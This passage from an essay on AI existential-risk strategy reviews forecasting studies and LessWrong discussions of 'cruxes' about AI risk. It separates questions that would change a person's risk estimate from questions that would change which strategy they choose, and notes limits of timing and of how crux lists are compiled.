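In a related study, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events that would significantly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewers arranged these events in a "conditional tree", in which some questions assume a particular answer to an earlier one, and turned them into 75 forecasting questions.

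Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions and the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later years, they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

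So people can make a much better list than the one they produce by following their interests. But even the best question, whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, captured only 6.3% of the maximum value, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

The superforecasters learned more from questions about concrete harms, while the experts learned more from questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI successfully. Since superforecasters did the scoring, the ranking partly reflects what would change their minds.

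### From beliefs to strategies

Both studies measure changes in beliefs about risk, but a strategy map needs decision cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the choice of strategy. An answer can change beliefs about risk without changing that choice, and the reverse can also happen.

With the payoffs used earlier, a decisive act is the better choice only if the leader's AI has more than a 69% chance of being trustworthy. An adviser who puts this chance at 20% and one who puts it at 60% would both recommend negotiating. A discovery that moved the first adviser to 60% would be a large belief crux but wouldn't change the advice.

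People can also agree on the risk but choose different strategies. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of a trustworthy AI at 80%, and so both value a decisive act at 28 units. If one values negotiating at 10 units and the other at 40, the first will recommend the act and the second will recommend negotiating.

A decision crux can even have no value as a belief crux. Suppose a government thinks inspections are equally likely to work or fail. If they work, a treaty leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe and racing leaves 25%. If they fail, the figures are reversed. Once the government knows which is true, it will choose the strategy that leaves 15%, so its estimate of the risk is the same after either answer. The question therefore has no value by the study's measure. But choosing without the answer would leave an average risk of 20%, so learning it lowers the risk by five percentage points.

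One of the 2023 skeptics wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. For this person, settling which figure is right might not change what governments should do. Other skeptics also called a risk of 1% high. The camps may still disagree on strategy, since a government that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 25% may accept very different sacrifices to reduce it.

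The studies' conditional forecasts are also hard for strategists to use. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their estimates if an event happened, and most seem to have considered everything the event would reveal about the world, as well as its effects. For example, strict AI regulation might lower the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming. A forecaster who thinks the rules help could therefore still raise their estimate of the risk after hearing that they had passed. A government deciding whether to pass the rules needs to know only what the rules themselves would do.

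Warning shots raise the same question. In the conditional-trees study, experts thought extinction more likely if AI caused certain kinds of visible harm first. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised that they were so confident, because a visible disaster could also frighten governments into acting. A single conditional forecast combines the evidence that AI is dangerous with the effect on governments, which might make a treaty possible. A strategist needs to separate them.

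To find decision cruxes, researchers could give both camps the same short list of strategies and ask which one they would choose under each possible answer to a question. A question would score well if its answer led people who had disagreed to choose the same strategy, even if their risk estimates remained far apart.

### Do people's lists converge?

If a few cruxes settled most choices, we might expect people who think carefully about AI strategy to list the same ones. Two informal online discussions give some idea of whether they do. Neither is a survey, and both took place among readers of LessWrong, a forum whose members worry about AI more than most people do.

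Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. They suggested five:

- when transformative AI will arrive
- how much harder it is to build an aligned AI than an unaligned one
- whether developers will train all the advanced systems in the same way
- whether one organization or many will control them
- how fast takeoff will be

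Readers posted 28 answers, some of which repeated these suggestions. Several resemble variables from earlier sections, such as whether the most powerful systems will be publicly available (diffusion) and how well society can withstand pressure from AI systems (the offense–defense balance). None is directly about how far ahead the leader will be. Three are about whether people will see the danger in time, so readers also noticed the importance of warnings, which the seven-variable map leaves out.

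The answers were bound to vary, though, because the rules called for variables importantly different from those already listed. The votes didn't settle the order of importance either. Readers first voted down the variable about one organization or many, which surprised Kokotajlo, and then someone strongly voted it up. The poll also covered both predicting and influencing how AI goes, so an answer could be a belief crux, a decision crux or both.

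A later thread, *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, collected participants' belief cruxes, defined as propositions that have a 5% to 95% chance of being true and whose truth would shift the person's estimate of existential risk by at least 5%. If this means five percentage points, nobody who puts the risk below 0.25% can have a crux, because a 5% chance of a 5% risk already contributes 0.25%. The median skeptic in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12%, and so would have had no cruxes to list.

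The thread's opening post suggests familiar variables such as takeoff speed, the offense–defense balance and whether the world could pause after a clear warning. The replies mostly discuss other questions. One person's most important crux is whether AI will become more capable through better architectures or through more training data. Another gives six claims, most of them technical, with probabilities from 75% to 95%. A third asks how much better GPT-5 will be than GPT-4, which GPT-5's release has since answered. Another reply says that people give different estimates partly because some consider only the first few years after human-level AI, a difference of definition that no discovery about AI would resolve.

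The two discussions therefore give little support to the idea that a few cruxes are obvious to everyone. They don't refute it, because many of the technical questions are different ways of asking how hard alignment is. A map could group them under that one variable, though researchers would still have to decide which to study.

### When a short list misleads

A crux is useless for a decision if its answer comes too late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and struggle to find good early indicators of long-run outcomes. A laboratory that must choose in 2028 can't base its choice on the answer to a question that may stay open until the end of 2030.

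The chance of learning an answer in time can change which crux comes first. In the earlier example, learning how hard alignment is was worth 0.125 and learning whether verification works was worth 0.075. If there is a 20% chance of learning the first in time and a 60% chance of learning the second, the values fall to 0.025 and 0.045. A funder should then start with verification, although alignment difficulty is the bigger crux.

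Cruxes can also matter in combination, like the two variables in the previous section that were worth nothing separately. A list that ranks each question on its own can't show this. Participants in the 2023 study weren't asked how they would update if several surprising things happened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the events are probably related, since AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy AI by itself in a world where METR finds signs of power-seeking. One person in the thread says their date for advanced AI could move by more than ten years if two of their claims both turned out to be false.

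Finally, a list of cruxes may reflect the views of whoever wrote it. If a funder had asked only the concerned camp for cruxes in 2023, alignment research would have dominated the list, and progress in lethal technologies would have been missing. Answers to the camp's questions might not have persuaded anyone else either. One of its top cruxes was whether alignment would have a theoretical solution by 2030, as judged by a panel the camp would choose. A "yes" would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged.

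Some disagreements can't become forecasting questions. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the participants' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Evidence can in principle settle factual and causal disputes, but not moral ones, such as whether the interests of future generations count in Bostrom's model.
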